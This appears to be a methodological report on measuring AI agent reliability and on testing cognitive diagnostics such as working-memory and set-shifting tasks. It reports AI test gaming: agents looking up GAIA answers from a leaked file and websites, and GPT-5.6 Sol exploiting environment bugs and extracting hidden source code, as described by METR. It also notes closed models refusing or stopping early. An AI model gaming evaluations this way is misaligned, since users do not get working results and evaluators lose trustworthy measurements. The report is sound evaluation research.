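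Weak agents can therefore look robust. On Princeton's leaderboard, the three agents with accuracy below 30% score between .92 and .95 on robustness, while the four most accurate score between .94 and .97. If a task counted as a success only when the agent completed it under both the original and the changed conditions, the measure would need no division or cap, and newly completed tasks could not hide newly failed ones.

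### Reliability over longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues studied how agents' success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. In the standard harness, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

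Some models lost much more than others:

| Model | Shortest tasks (%) | Rank | Longest tasks (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 1 | 66.7 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 2= | 82.8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 2= | 79.8 | 2= |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 4 | 79.8 | 2= |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 5 | 51.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 6 | 34.3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 7 | 54.5 | 6 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 8 | 55.6 | 5 |
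| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 9 | 8.1 | 9= |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 10 | 8.1 | 9= |

Khanal and colleagues emphasise GLM's fall from first on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest. Its first place is uncertain, because the top four models are within two points on the shortest tasks, and another table in the same paper gives GLM 91%, which would make it fourth at both lengths. They also describe Llama 3.3 70B as climbing to third or fourth, but these scores put it sixth. The most convincing reversal is between Qwen3 30B and Mistral 24B. Qwen3 leads by about two points on the shortest tasks and trails by 21 on the longest.

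Tau-b between the two columns of scores is .60, but nearly all of that agreement comes from large differences in quality. The top four, middle four and bottom two contain the same models in both columns, while five of the six pairs within the middle four change order. A developer choosing between similar models could therefore learn little from short tasks.

These rankings describe average success on long tasks rather than repeatability. Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" with pass^k, but they base the published curves and rankings on single-run success. They also propose a variance amplification factor, which compares how much results vary on long and short tasks. This factor mostly follows from the average success rates. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and applying this formula to MiniMax's averages gives an amplification of 2.4,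 close to the reported 2.6. The factor is high for strong models because they succeed often on short tasks and less often on long ones, and low for models that fail at nearly all tasks.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of task length for an agent. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes can require four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people as long. As tasks got longer, a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks fell from .90 to .44 in software engineering but only from .74 to .71 in document processing. A criterion for long tasks should record the number of dependent steps as well as human time.

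### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines task length and success in one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent has a predicted success rate of one half. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to results from over a hundred software tasks. The curve has the form

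P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[b × log₂(t/h)])

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. Setting P to .80 gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.386/b).

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. If both have a 50% horizon of two hours, an agent with slope b = .6 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, and one with b = 1.2 has an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to dependable work, but it adds information only where the slopes differ, because both horizons would rank models with the same slope identically.

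Neither horizon measures repeatability. Two agents could have the same 80% horizon even if one always succeeds on four fifths of tasks of that length and the other succeeds on each task four times in five. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

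METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task suite as nearly saturated. A study that included several models near the 16-hour limit could not rank them by horizon, so any correlation with a diagnostic would depend mostly on the weaker models.

### Deficiency and contamination

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the outcome that matters. Tool-use accuracy is deficient as a measure of agent reliability because it omits repeatability. A diagnostic could predict accuracy well and still be useless for choosing an agent that has to do the same job every night. A criterion is contaminated if its scores vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Contamination is most harmful when the same irrelevant influence also affects the diagnostic, because that influence then creates a correlation between the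 diagnostic and the criterion.

Suppose a quarter of the models in a panel tend to write long answers, and both the diagnostic and the agent tasks have a tight output limit that lowers these models' scores by 30 points on each. Otherwise the two scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 15 points. The shared penalty adds .25 × .75 × 30² ≈ 169 to the variance of each score and to their covariance. The resulting correlation is 169/(169 + 225) = .43, even though the capacity the diagnostic tests is unrelated to success on the agent tasks. A shared answer format or a shared language-model grader can have the same effect.

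Agents can also contaminate a criterion by finding the answers. Princeton's researchers found that their harness gave agents access to a file of GAIA's answers, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that agents sometimes went straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the same answer in every run will appear both accurate and consistent. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked common websites that host the answers.

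Grading errors affect the measures differently. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the clean tasks, and calibration improved too, since a wrong key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. An agent that gives the correct answer in all five runs, and is marked wrong each time because of a wrong key, is still perfectly consistent. Random grading errors lower pass^k especially sharply. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of successful runs, even a perfect agent has a pass^8 of only .95⁸ = .66.

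The rules for scoring can matter more than any of these errors. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends on what happens to these runs:

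| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

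For agent reliability, counting cheating as failure is the most defensible rule, because someone who asked for working code hasn't received it if the agent has only fooled the tests. But the score then reflects how often a model cheats as well as how well it works, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. If the strongest models in a panel also cheated most, a diagnostic of working memory could correlate positively with the reliability score when cheating counts as success and negatively when it counts as failure. A study should fix the rule before seeing any results, and report the rate of cheating and the correlation under the alternative rules.

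### How many runs and tasks

If the aim is to estimate average success, more tasks are worth more than more runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an agent's mean score as

variance = σb²/n + σw²/(nT)

with n tasks and T runs of each. For a fixed budget of nT runs, the second term stays the same whatever the division, so adding tasks reduces the total. With 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs.

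This advice applies only to average success. A study that runs each task only once cannot measure repeatability. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. METR runs each task six times. Success on all eight runs (pass^8) is also a noisier measure than average success over the same runs. For an agent with a .9 probability of success on each of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for average success and 5 for pass^8. This noise shrinks the correlation a study can observe.

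Missing runs can distort a measure of reliability more than noise does. In a trial run by Khanal and colleagues, three free models used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which raised their apparent success by up to 15%. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that uneven completion can affect a ranking, and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts to differences between runs. A study should repeat runs that stop because of an outage, count runs in which the agent itself uses up its time or budget as failures, and publish every model's completion rate.

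### Holding the harness fixed

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how much the harness matters by analysing about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, along with a smaller second dataset. They separated differences between models from the tendency of particular models to do better on particular tasks or in particular harnesses. The share of variance in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models is

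share = M / (M + I/n + H/h + E/(nh))

where M is the variance between models, I the variance from combinations of model and task, H the variance from combinations of model and harness, E the remaining noise, n the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. The general difficulty of a task doesn't appear because it affects all models alike.

If M = 1, I = 2, H = .5 and E = 3.3, the share is .64 with 100 tasks in one harness, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to .67. Running 33 tasks in each of three harnesses takes about as many runs and raises the share to .79.

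The actual data show the same pattern. The share was .935 to .994 when Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and harness, but .148 to .841 when they ranked the models themselves. Adding tasks without limit would have raised the models' figures by at most .097. Agreement between rankings from two different harnesses ranged from .151 on a web-browsing benchmark to .852 on one for reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough, since most benchmarks used only two or three harnesses, and the interval for the lowest runs from .004 to .577.

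Khanal and colleagues saw such an effect when they added a notepad to their standard harness. Partial-credit scores on the longer tasks did not change for MiniMax but fell from .85 to .71 for Kimi, which dropped from third place to fourth. If each model runs in a different harness, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference between two agents comes from the models. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model after trying it on a few tasks, which makes sense for estimating the best the model can do. A study that tests a diagnostic of models should give them all the same harness, tools, instructions and budget.

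A fixed harness makes the comparison fair, but it limits the conclusion to models in that harness. Any broader claim requires testing every model in at least a second harness, on at least some of the tasks.

### A defensible primary criterion

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also recommend linking results to a versioned description of how they were measured. For a study of cognitive diagnostics, the primary criterion could be the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on all k runs, with the details of the measurement settled in advance.

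| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Success | The final state is correct, and the agent has broken no rule and has not cheated. Asking for help counts as success only on tasks that state when an agent should do so. |
| Tasks | About 100 tasks in several bands of length, with some too hard for the strongest model. At least two people check the instructions and answer keys. |
| Runs | Eight per task, half under the original conditions and half with preset rewordings and tool faults. The same conditions apply to every model. |
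| Value of k | Chosen on models outside the study so that scores are neither mostly zero nor mostly perfect. |
| Harness | One fixed version for all models, with a second harness on a subset of tasks. |
| Scoring | Programs check the final state, with no answer format, output limit or grader in common with the diagnostic. People review suspicious runs and a random sample of the rest. |
| Secondary results | Average success, results by task length, and rates of cheating, rule violations and incomplete runs. |

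Studies need to report average success alongside the primary reliability score because the two will usually rise together. If a diagnostic predicts both equally well, it may be measuring capability rather than reliability.

With 30 models, this design needs 24,000 runs in the main harness, about as many as Khanal and colleagues completed. They used inexpensive open-weight models with strict limits on each run, and estimated their total cost at 80 to 120 dollars. The nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed cost more than 47,000 dollars to run in full, so the choice of models and tasks will largely determine whether a study can afford eight runs of each task per model.

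## Making the diagnostic score interpretable

A low correlation between a diagnostic and agent reliability can mean that the capacity doesn't matter, or only that the diagnostic scores were mostly noise. A high correlation can come from a shared answer format. Before computing the correlation, a researcher needs to know that the diagnostic ranks models in the same order when it is repeated or reworded, and that few models score near zero or the maximum. The researcher also needs a discriminant control.

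### Large effects and poor rankings

Some of the best-established tasks in experimental psychology rank people inconsistently. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace the problem to two meanings of "reliable". To an experimenter, a reliable effect nearly always replicates. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they do worse when the word names a different colour. Several laboratories ran the same procedure, and all of them found this effect. To a researcher who studies individual differences, a reliable test puts people in the same order each time, which is what repeatability means.

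The two can conflict because differences between individuals help one and hurt the other. If V is the variance of the true differences, E the variance of the noise and N the number of individuals,

repeatability = V / (V + E)

t = average effect / √[(V + E) / N]

where t measures how clearly the average effect differs from zero. More noise lowers both. But as Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains, a larger V raises repeatability and lowers t. Experimenters who keep the tasks with the most dependable effects therefore tend to keep tasks on which people differ little.

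Suppose two tests each lower accuracy from 90% to 60% on average across 20 models. With 100 items in each condition, each model's measured drop has a standard error of about 5.7 points.

| | Models differ little | Models differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (points) | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of true drops | 3 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| t | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| Repeatability | .21 | .87 |

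The effect is much clearer on the test where models differ little, but that test is nearly useless for ranking them. If the true drops correlated .60 with a perfectly measured criterion, the expected correlation would be .60 × √.21 = .28 for this test and .56 for the other.

Psychologists have found two ways to make scores more repeatable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that encourage people to process the conflicting information and gave repeatable individual scores in under 100 trials per task. The other way is to run more trials, which raised repeatability among the more than 250 participants in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*. This is much easier with models because they don't tire. In the example above, using 1,500 items per condition instead of 100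 would raise the repeatability from .21 to .80.

Wide differences between models can also make a test look more precise than it is. *CogBattery* compared halves or alternate forms of its 13 tests and found repeatabilities between .869 and .999 for all but one, but its models span a nearly 400-fold range of sizes. A test with a repeatability of .95 in that panel would have a repeatability of only .68 among models whose true scores spread a third as widely. A study of strong models should therefore estimate repeatability among strong models.

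### Floors, ceilings and wording

The exception in *CogBattery* was a wagering task, with a repeatability of .515. The model decides whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar, then bets one or two sweets on its answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. Gemma3 27B, for example, classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The task was meant to measure a model's insight into its own knowledge, but for these 30 models it mostly measured a preference for a label.

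Scores at the floor can also look perfectly repeatable. In the *WMIP* study of score tracking, Hou and colleagues generated four sets of core items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.2-1B scored zero on all four, so their scores did not vary between sets. GPT-4.1-mini, in the middle of the range, varied by 40 percentage points, although each set had only 15 items. Longer sequences would not have helped rank the models, since none got more than two of 20 items right at 50 or more updates. Researchers can avoid such extremes with newer batteries such as *Reflection-Bench*, whose difficulty they can adjust after trying the test on models outside the study.

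The ranking of models depended more on wording than on the particular items. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets of core items averaged .821, so about 91% of pairs of models kept their order, ignoring ties. Between the rankings from five wordings of another 30 items, tau averaged .674, or about 84% of pairs. Sonnet scored 0 out of 30 with the original wording and 27 with a casual one. With only one wording, researchers therefore cannot separate a model's capacity from its reaction to that wording. An average over several wordings, chosen in advance, is a better score.

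### What the response protocol changes

The largest differences came from the rules for answering. Scores rose from 31.7% to 88.0% when models wrote out their steps, but this comparison combines a higher output limit, a new instruction and a different way of scoring. Hou and colleagues ran intermediate conditions that make it possible to separate these three changes. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 1,080, with 18 models each answering the same 60 items.

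| Instruction and output limit | Answer must contain exactly one integer | Last integer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final number, 16 tokens | 342 (31.7%) | 355 (32.9%) |
| Only the final number, 512 tokens | 342 (31.7%) | 550 (50.9%) |
| Reworded instructions, 16 tokens | 430 (39.8%) | 449 (41.6%) |
| Write steps, then the answer, 512 tokens | 2 (0.2%) | 950 (88.0%) |

When the last integer counted as the answer, the higher limit alone added 195 correct answers, 191 of them from the four models that had run out of room on most items. The other 14 models went from 329 to 333 correct answers out of 840, then to 711 when the prompt asked for written steps.

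The higher limit mostly helped models that ignored the instruction to give only the final number. With written steps, Falcon3-3B's score rose from 55 to 59 of 60 items, and Falcon3-10B's rose from 20 to 60. On the same 60 problems, Sonnet can tie for last among the 18 models with none right or tie for first with all of them right. Its score of zero under the 16-token limit shows that it did not answer in the required form, but is almost no evidence of whether it can keep track of a score.

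In *CogBattery*, the software constrained the form of the answer in 12 of the 13 tasks, and 99.97% of the records were technically valid. Constraining the form prevents written steps better than cutting off an answer does, though forcing an immediate answer may handicap models trained to reason in writing. Agents can usually write things down, so a test that forbids it may measure a capacity they rarely need. A longer sequence with written steps would be closer to how agents usually work, and might avoid the ceiling that most models reached on the short sequence. Whichever protocol a study uses, it should report cut-off and malformed answers separately from wrong ones.

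### Matching the control to the diagnostic

A discriminant control should resemble the diagnostic in everything except the demand of interest. The single-step arithmetic control in *WMIP* falls short because its prompts are much shorter than those of the core items. A later pair of tests comes closer. Each item gives starting values for twelve entities and a list of updates, and the question is about one, two or four of the entities. In the control, the updates apply only to the other entities, so the right answer is the starting value. The number, order and size of the updates stay the same.

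Models scored 9 to 28 percentage points higher on the control than on the tracking items, depending on how many values they had to report. Llama-3.3-70B answered 53 of 60 control items correctly but only 4 of 60 tracking items, so its difficulty was clearly with the updates. But average accuracy on the control was only 38% to 52%, mostly because answers were cut off. Even when nine locally run models gave well-formed answers to single-value questions, 86 of those 95 answers had the wrong starting value. Many failures on the tracking items must therefore have causes other than updating.

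The obvious next step is to subtract the control score from the diagnostic score, but the result may be too noisy to use. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* notes that researchers often blame difference scores for poor repeatability. If two tests have equal spread and the same repeatability R, and correlate r with each other, the repeatability of the difference is

(R − r) / (1 − r).

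When each test has a repeatability of R = .90 and the two tests correlate at r = .80, the difference between their scores has a repeatability of only .50. Entering both scores in a regression has the same problem, because it also relies on the small part that the tests don't share. Using nine times as many items in each test would raise the repeatability of the difference to .90.

### Whether "working memory" names anything in models

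Even a precise score can have a misleading name. Psychologists group digit span (repeating a list of digits), n-back (matching a letter to one shown earlier) and operation span under working memory partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Hou and colleagues tested whether such groupings hold in language models, using 13 tasks sorted by origin into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition.

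The researchers left out one model family at a time and used the others to forecast its score on each task. The baseline forecast used one broad score summarising the other 12 tasks. The extended forecast added the model's average on the remaining tasks in the same group, after removing what the broad score already explained. If working memory were a distinct capacity in models, digit span and operation span should improve the forecast of n-back.

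Adding the groups reduced the forecasting error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. The researchers then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. Of these arbitrary divisions, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychological one.

The correlations between tasks support the same conclusion. Tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly with each other than with tasks in different groups (difference −.021, interval −.085 to .066). Digit span and n-back correlated .317 in 345 people but only .076 in the models, even though both tests were highly repeatable in the models. Digit span in the models correlated much more strongly with Stroop accuracy (.44), which psychologists treat as a measure of cognitive control.

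A null result needs evidence that the method could have detected an effect. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores with grouping about as strong as in people. In 97 sets, at most 5% of random divisions did as well as the true one, so the comparison with random groups would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in people. The interval for the gain in accuracy excluded zero in only 26 sets, so it was a much less sensitive test. The direct comparison of grouping in people and models was also inconclusive (difference .180, interval −.102 to .371).

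Hou and colleagues warn that the result applies only to these 13 text versions and does not show that models lack the abilities. The adaptations may have removed what the original tasks had in common. The digits and earlier letters stay visible in the prompt, so a model can repeat nine digits mostly by copying. Models did this correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits in reverse, models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. Tests that required models to hold information might form a group.

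Until someone shows that a task measures working memory in language models, a study should name its predictor after the task, such as "n-back accuracy". It also should not average several tasks into a working-memory score based only on human data. A claim about working memory would need at least two different tests of it whose scores correlate after controlling for general ability.

### A set-shifting test inside the harness

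Some newer diagnostics are less simple than laboratory tests but closer to agent work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turns card sorting into a tool-choice problem. An agent schedules meetings using three groups of tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at any time. The working group changes without warning, and the agent can detect the change only when its calls start to fail.

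A run lasts up to 90 turns. Group A works for the first 15 and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways: the group that works returns to A, changes to C, or stays at B. After another 25 turns, the two changed branches each split into three again. The unchanged branch is the control. It starts from the same history, so a difference between branches comes from the shift or from chance, not from an earlier choice or a general preference for certain tools.

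Four models completed 16 runs each. The table compares the control with the change to the unfamiliar group C. A turn counts as completed if the agent uses at least one working scheduling tool and the required supporting tools, and takes no forbidden action such as sending an email.

| Model | Calls to the working group, no change (%) | Calls to the working group, change to C (%) | Turns completed, no change (%) | Turns completed, change to C (%) |
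|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 25 | 98 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 | 40 | 94 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40 | 17 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 | 23 | 80 | 39 |

In the control, where nothing had changed, GPT-5.5 still sent only about half of its calls to the working group. Without that comparison, its 25% would look like a failure to adapt. GPT-5.5 tended to try several groups in the same turn, which uses extra calls but usually includes a group that works. Ye multiplies the shares after each change to get a score called set-shifting accuracy. On this branch DeepSeek scores .38 and GPT-5.5 only .14, although GPT-5.5 completes far more turns. A researcher who used this score as the only diagnostic could conclude that flexibility makes agents less dependable, when GPT-5.5's score is low partly because it takes a sensible precaution.

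Instructions also affected these scores. When Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had just worked and to switch after a failure, average set-shifting accuracy rose from .14 to .86 for GPT-5.5 and from .38 to .74 for DeepSeek, but barely changed for the other two models. The stronger models were therefore able to shift, and their low scores reflected their habits under a default prompt. Those habits may still matter more than ability for an agent that works under the same prompt. In a second harness, three of the models kept their patterns, though each had only four runs.

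Turns completed cannot serve as an independent criterion for this test, because the same tool calls determine both measures. A separate criterion that includes tool faults, like the one proposed in the previous section, carries a similar risk. An agent that copes with failing tools in the diagnostic would probably cope with them in the criterion, even if it has no general capacity for shifting.

### Long outputs made of simple steps

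*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) presents Long-Transduction, which tests whether a model can keep applying a simple operation without losing its place. The model receives a long list and has to process every entry by doing a sum, sorting identifiers, looking up words or rearranging a table. The researchers vary the difficulty of each step, the format of the list, and the combined length of input and output, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each model is tested on 1,440 documents, five per setting.

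Accuracy per entry fell as documents got longer for all seven open-weight models tested over the full range, by an average of 62.8% relative to the shortest documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its accuracy still fell from .909 to .554. At the longest length, it got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries. Removing the numbers that identify each line lowered sorting and lookup accuracy by about two thirds. Models often sorted the wrong identifiers correctly, so they had probably understood the operation but read the wrong part of the input.

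These comparisons show more precisely where a model fails than a single score would. They also show that counting only error-free documents creates a floor effect. At the longest length, DeepSeek completed 17.1% of documents without an error, Qwen3.5 122B completed 4.6%, and four of the seven models completed none. If errors were independent, even a model with 99.9% accuracy per entry would complete .999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% of 1,000-entry documents without an error. Perfect completion is closer to what a user needs, but accuracy per entry ranks these models much better.

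The task still has no tools, no planning and no chance to notice an error and recover. Agents on long tasks often rely on written reasoning, but the researchers switched it off, or set it to the lowest level when they couldn't switch it off. They left out closed models because these frequently refused, stopped early or asked for clarification. A study using the test would have to include these models and measure that behavior, since many working agents run on them.

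### Interactive versions of clinical tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that stays closer to the original human tests. It combines abstract pattern puzzles, card sorting and a search for tokens hidden in boxes. In the search task, the model opens one box at a time and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. The search score is the share of tokens the model finds, multiplied by one minus the ratio of avoidable errors to valid guesses.

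The search task is a standard test of working memory because people have to remember which boxes they have opened. Models instead receive the full history of their moves. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that this replaces remembering with reading a long context, but argue that the test still requires the other part of working memory, which is using and updating information. Eleven people scored .900 without a history and .981 with one, so remembering accounted for much of their difficulty. The adapted test may still be useful for agents, which also work from a record of their actions. But it measures a different mixture of skills, so a correlation with its scores would not support a claim about holding information in mind.

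Some scores were unstable even with identical settings. Across three runs of the easy search task with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 with a standard deviation of .38. On the pattern puzzles, the ranking of models changed with the answer format. With multiple-choice answers, Grok 4 Fast scored .690, Claude Sonnet 4 .560 and GPT-5 .540. When models had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 scored .605, Grok .555 and Claude .385.

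Haznitrama and colleagues also paired each test with an outside benchmark that seemed to require the same skill. The pattern puzzles correlated .87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, across six models. The search task correlated .43 with a benchmark of answering questions over long contexts, and card sorting correlated .24 with a task-switching benchmark, each across ten models. The approximate 95% intervals for these last two correlations are −.27 to .83 and −.46 to .76, so either could be negative or strongly positive. The average of all three tests correlated .86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. The evidence that NeuroCognition as a whole measures general ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that its working-memory and flexibility tests measure those particular skills.

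### Prediction against explanation

A diagnostic that closely resembles an agent's work can predict the agent's reliability for more reasons, which makes a correlation harder to explain. The set-shifting test includes a harness, long histories and failing tools, all of which could also affect the agent's reliability. A correlation could therefore reflect flexibility, tool use, instruction following or habits in that harness. In the extreme case, researchers would predict performance on agent tasks from performance on other agent tasks. Those predictions might be very accurate, but researchers would learn nothing about cognitive capacities from them.

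Scores on short tests are easier to explain, but only if the test has a good control. Without one, the score-tracking probe is as ambiguous as an agent task, because differences in how well models do arithmetic or handle the answer format can produce the same ranking. No one has shown that diagnostics that more closely resemble agent tasks predict reliability better. None of these three newer studies compared its diagnostic with a separate measure of repeated success on long tasks.

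Ye's branching schedule shows that the trade-off between realism and interpretability isn't fixed. The agent works in a realistic harness, but the two branches differ only in whether the working tools change. A researcher could build a similar pair for state tracking by changing records the agent needs later in one branch of a long task and records it never uses again in the other. With enough runs to measure it precisely, the difference in success between the branches would be much easier to interpret than either score alone.

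A study meant to both forecast and explain agent reliability should include a short diagnostic with its matched control, and a small set of ordinary agent tasks that are not part of the criterion. If the agent tasks forecast reliability better, a developer choosing a model should use them. The diagnostic would then be worth running only if it identified a specific weakness that the developer could correct.

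## How many models are needed

Each model contributes one point to the scatter plot of diagnostic scores against agent reliability. More diagnostic items or agent runs would make that point more accurate but would not add another, so the precision of the correlation depends mainly on the number of models. Most questions about cognitive diagnostics require more models than current agent evaluations cover.

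### The sampling error of a correlation

Because r cannot exceed 1, estimates of a high correlation scatter unevenly around the true value. Fisher's z transformation removes most of this skew:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

standard error of z = 1 / √(N − 3)

where N is the number of models. A correlation of .60 has a z of .693. With 20 models the standard error is .243, so the 95% interval for z is .693 ± 1.96 × .243, or .218 to 1.168. Converted back, the interval for r runs from .21 to .82. The correlation is statistically significant, but the diagnostic could account for a twentieth of the variance in reliability or for two thirds of it.

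Smaller panels are still common. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) correlates scores across six memory systems for agents. The correlations between its four cognitive paradigms are all at least .85, while the lowest correlation between its six question types is .43. The paper concludes that the paradigms mostly reflect general competence and that some question types capture something different. But with only six systems, the confidence interval for .85 runs from .12 to .98 and the one for .43 from −.59 to .92, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

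The same formula gives the number of models a study needs in order to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the two-sided 5% level:

N = 3 + [(1.96 + .84) / z]²

| True correlation | Models for 80% power | Power with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | 29 | 62% |
| .30 | 85 | 25% |
| .20 | 194 | 13% |

Low power also inflates published correlations. With 20 models, only a correlation above about .44 is significant. If the true correlation is .30 and journals accept only significant results, every published estimate will be at least about 1.5 times the true value.

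Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, describe an online study in which the correlation between two personality questionnaires fell from .69 after 20 participants to .26 after 274. They then simulated studies by adding one case at a time and recorded when the estimate came within .10 of the true correlation and stayed there. For a true correlation of .50, 80% of the simulated studies had reached that point by 143 cases and 90% by 208. For a true correlation of .60, the figures were 104 and 150. For personality research, where correlations are usually lower, they generally recommend about 250 participants.

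The original code had a misplaced parenthesis, as nicebread explains in *corEvol*, a GitHub repository with the corrected version. The paper describes the tolerance of .10 as a distance in Fisher's z, but the code applied it to r. The published figures are correct in units of r. In units of z, about 260 cases are needed, regardless of the correlation.

Studies of language models will rarely include this many models, but researchers can accept a looser tolerance. When the true correlation was .50, 34 cases were enough to keep the estimate within .20 of it in 80% of the simulations, and 50 cases were enough in 90%. An estimate this rough can still show whether a screening test is useful.

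### Planning with Kendall's tau

These formulas apply to Pearson's r, while several of the existing studies report Kendall's tau. If both measures are normally distributed and related along a straight line, the two coefficients are linked by

r = sin(π × tau / 2).

If scores are normally distributed, a tau of .41 corresponds to an r of .60, and a tau of .19 to an r of .30. Testing tau requires about a tenth more models than the table lists, because tau uses slightly less of the information in the scores than r does.

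Panels of language models often violate the assumption. Suppose ten weak models and ten strong ones show no relation within either group, but every strong model beats every weak one on both measures. Tau is about .53 regardless of the gap between the groups, and the formula converts this to an r of .74. The actual r would be about .80 if the group averages were four standard deviations apart, and about .96 if they were ten apart. Ties at the maximum, such as those on the single-step arithmetic test, also violate the assumption. The conversion is useful for planning a study, but a researcher who has the scores should compute both coefficients from them.

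### Comparing a diagnostic with its control

Showing that a diagnostic predicts reliability better than its discriminant control is much harder than showing that it predicts at all. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, provide a simple test for this. It compares two correlations, r₁ and r₂, that share a criterion and come from the same subjects:

Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √[(N − 3) / (2(1 − rₓ)h)]

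h = (1 − f × m) / (1 − m)

f = (1 − rₓ) / [2(1 − m)], set to 1 if it comes out higher

Here z₁ and z₂ are the Fisher transformations of the two correlations, rₓ is the correlation between the two predictors, and m is the average of r₁² and r₂². A Z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the two-sided 5% level.

Suppose that a diagnostic correlates .60 with agent reliability, its control correlates .50, and the two tests correlate .70 with each other. Then m = .305, f = .216 and h = 1.344, and the difference between the z values is .144. For 80% power the expected Z must be 2.80, which requires

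N = 3 + 2.80² × 2(1 − .70) × 1.344 / .144² ≈ 310 models.

With 20 models, the chance of detecting this difference is about 10%.

| Correlation of the control with reliability | Models for 80% power |
|---|---|
| .50 | about 310 |
| .40 | 86 |
| .30 | 43 |

Detecting a given difference takes fewer models when the control closely matches the diagnostic. If the two tests correlate .90 instead of .70, distinguishing correlations of .60 and .50 takes about 110 models, because much of the chance variation affects both correlations alike and cancels out. But closely matched tests also tend to predict equally well, so the difference will probably be smaller.

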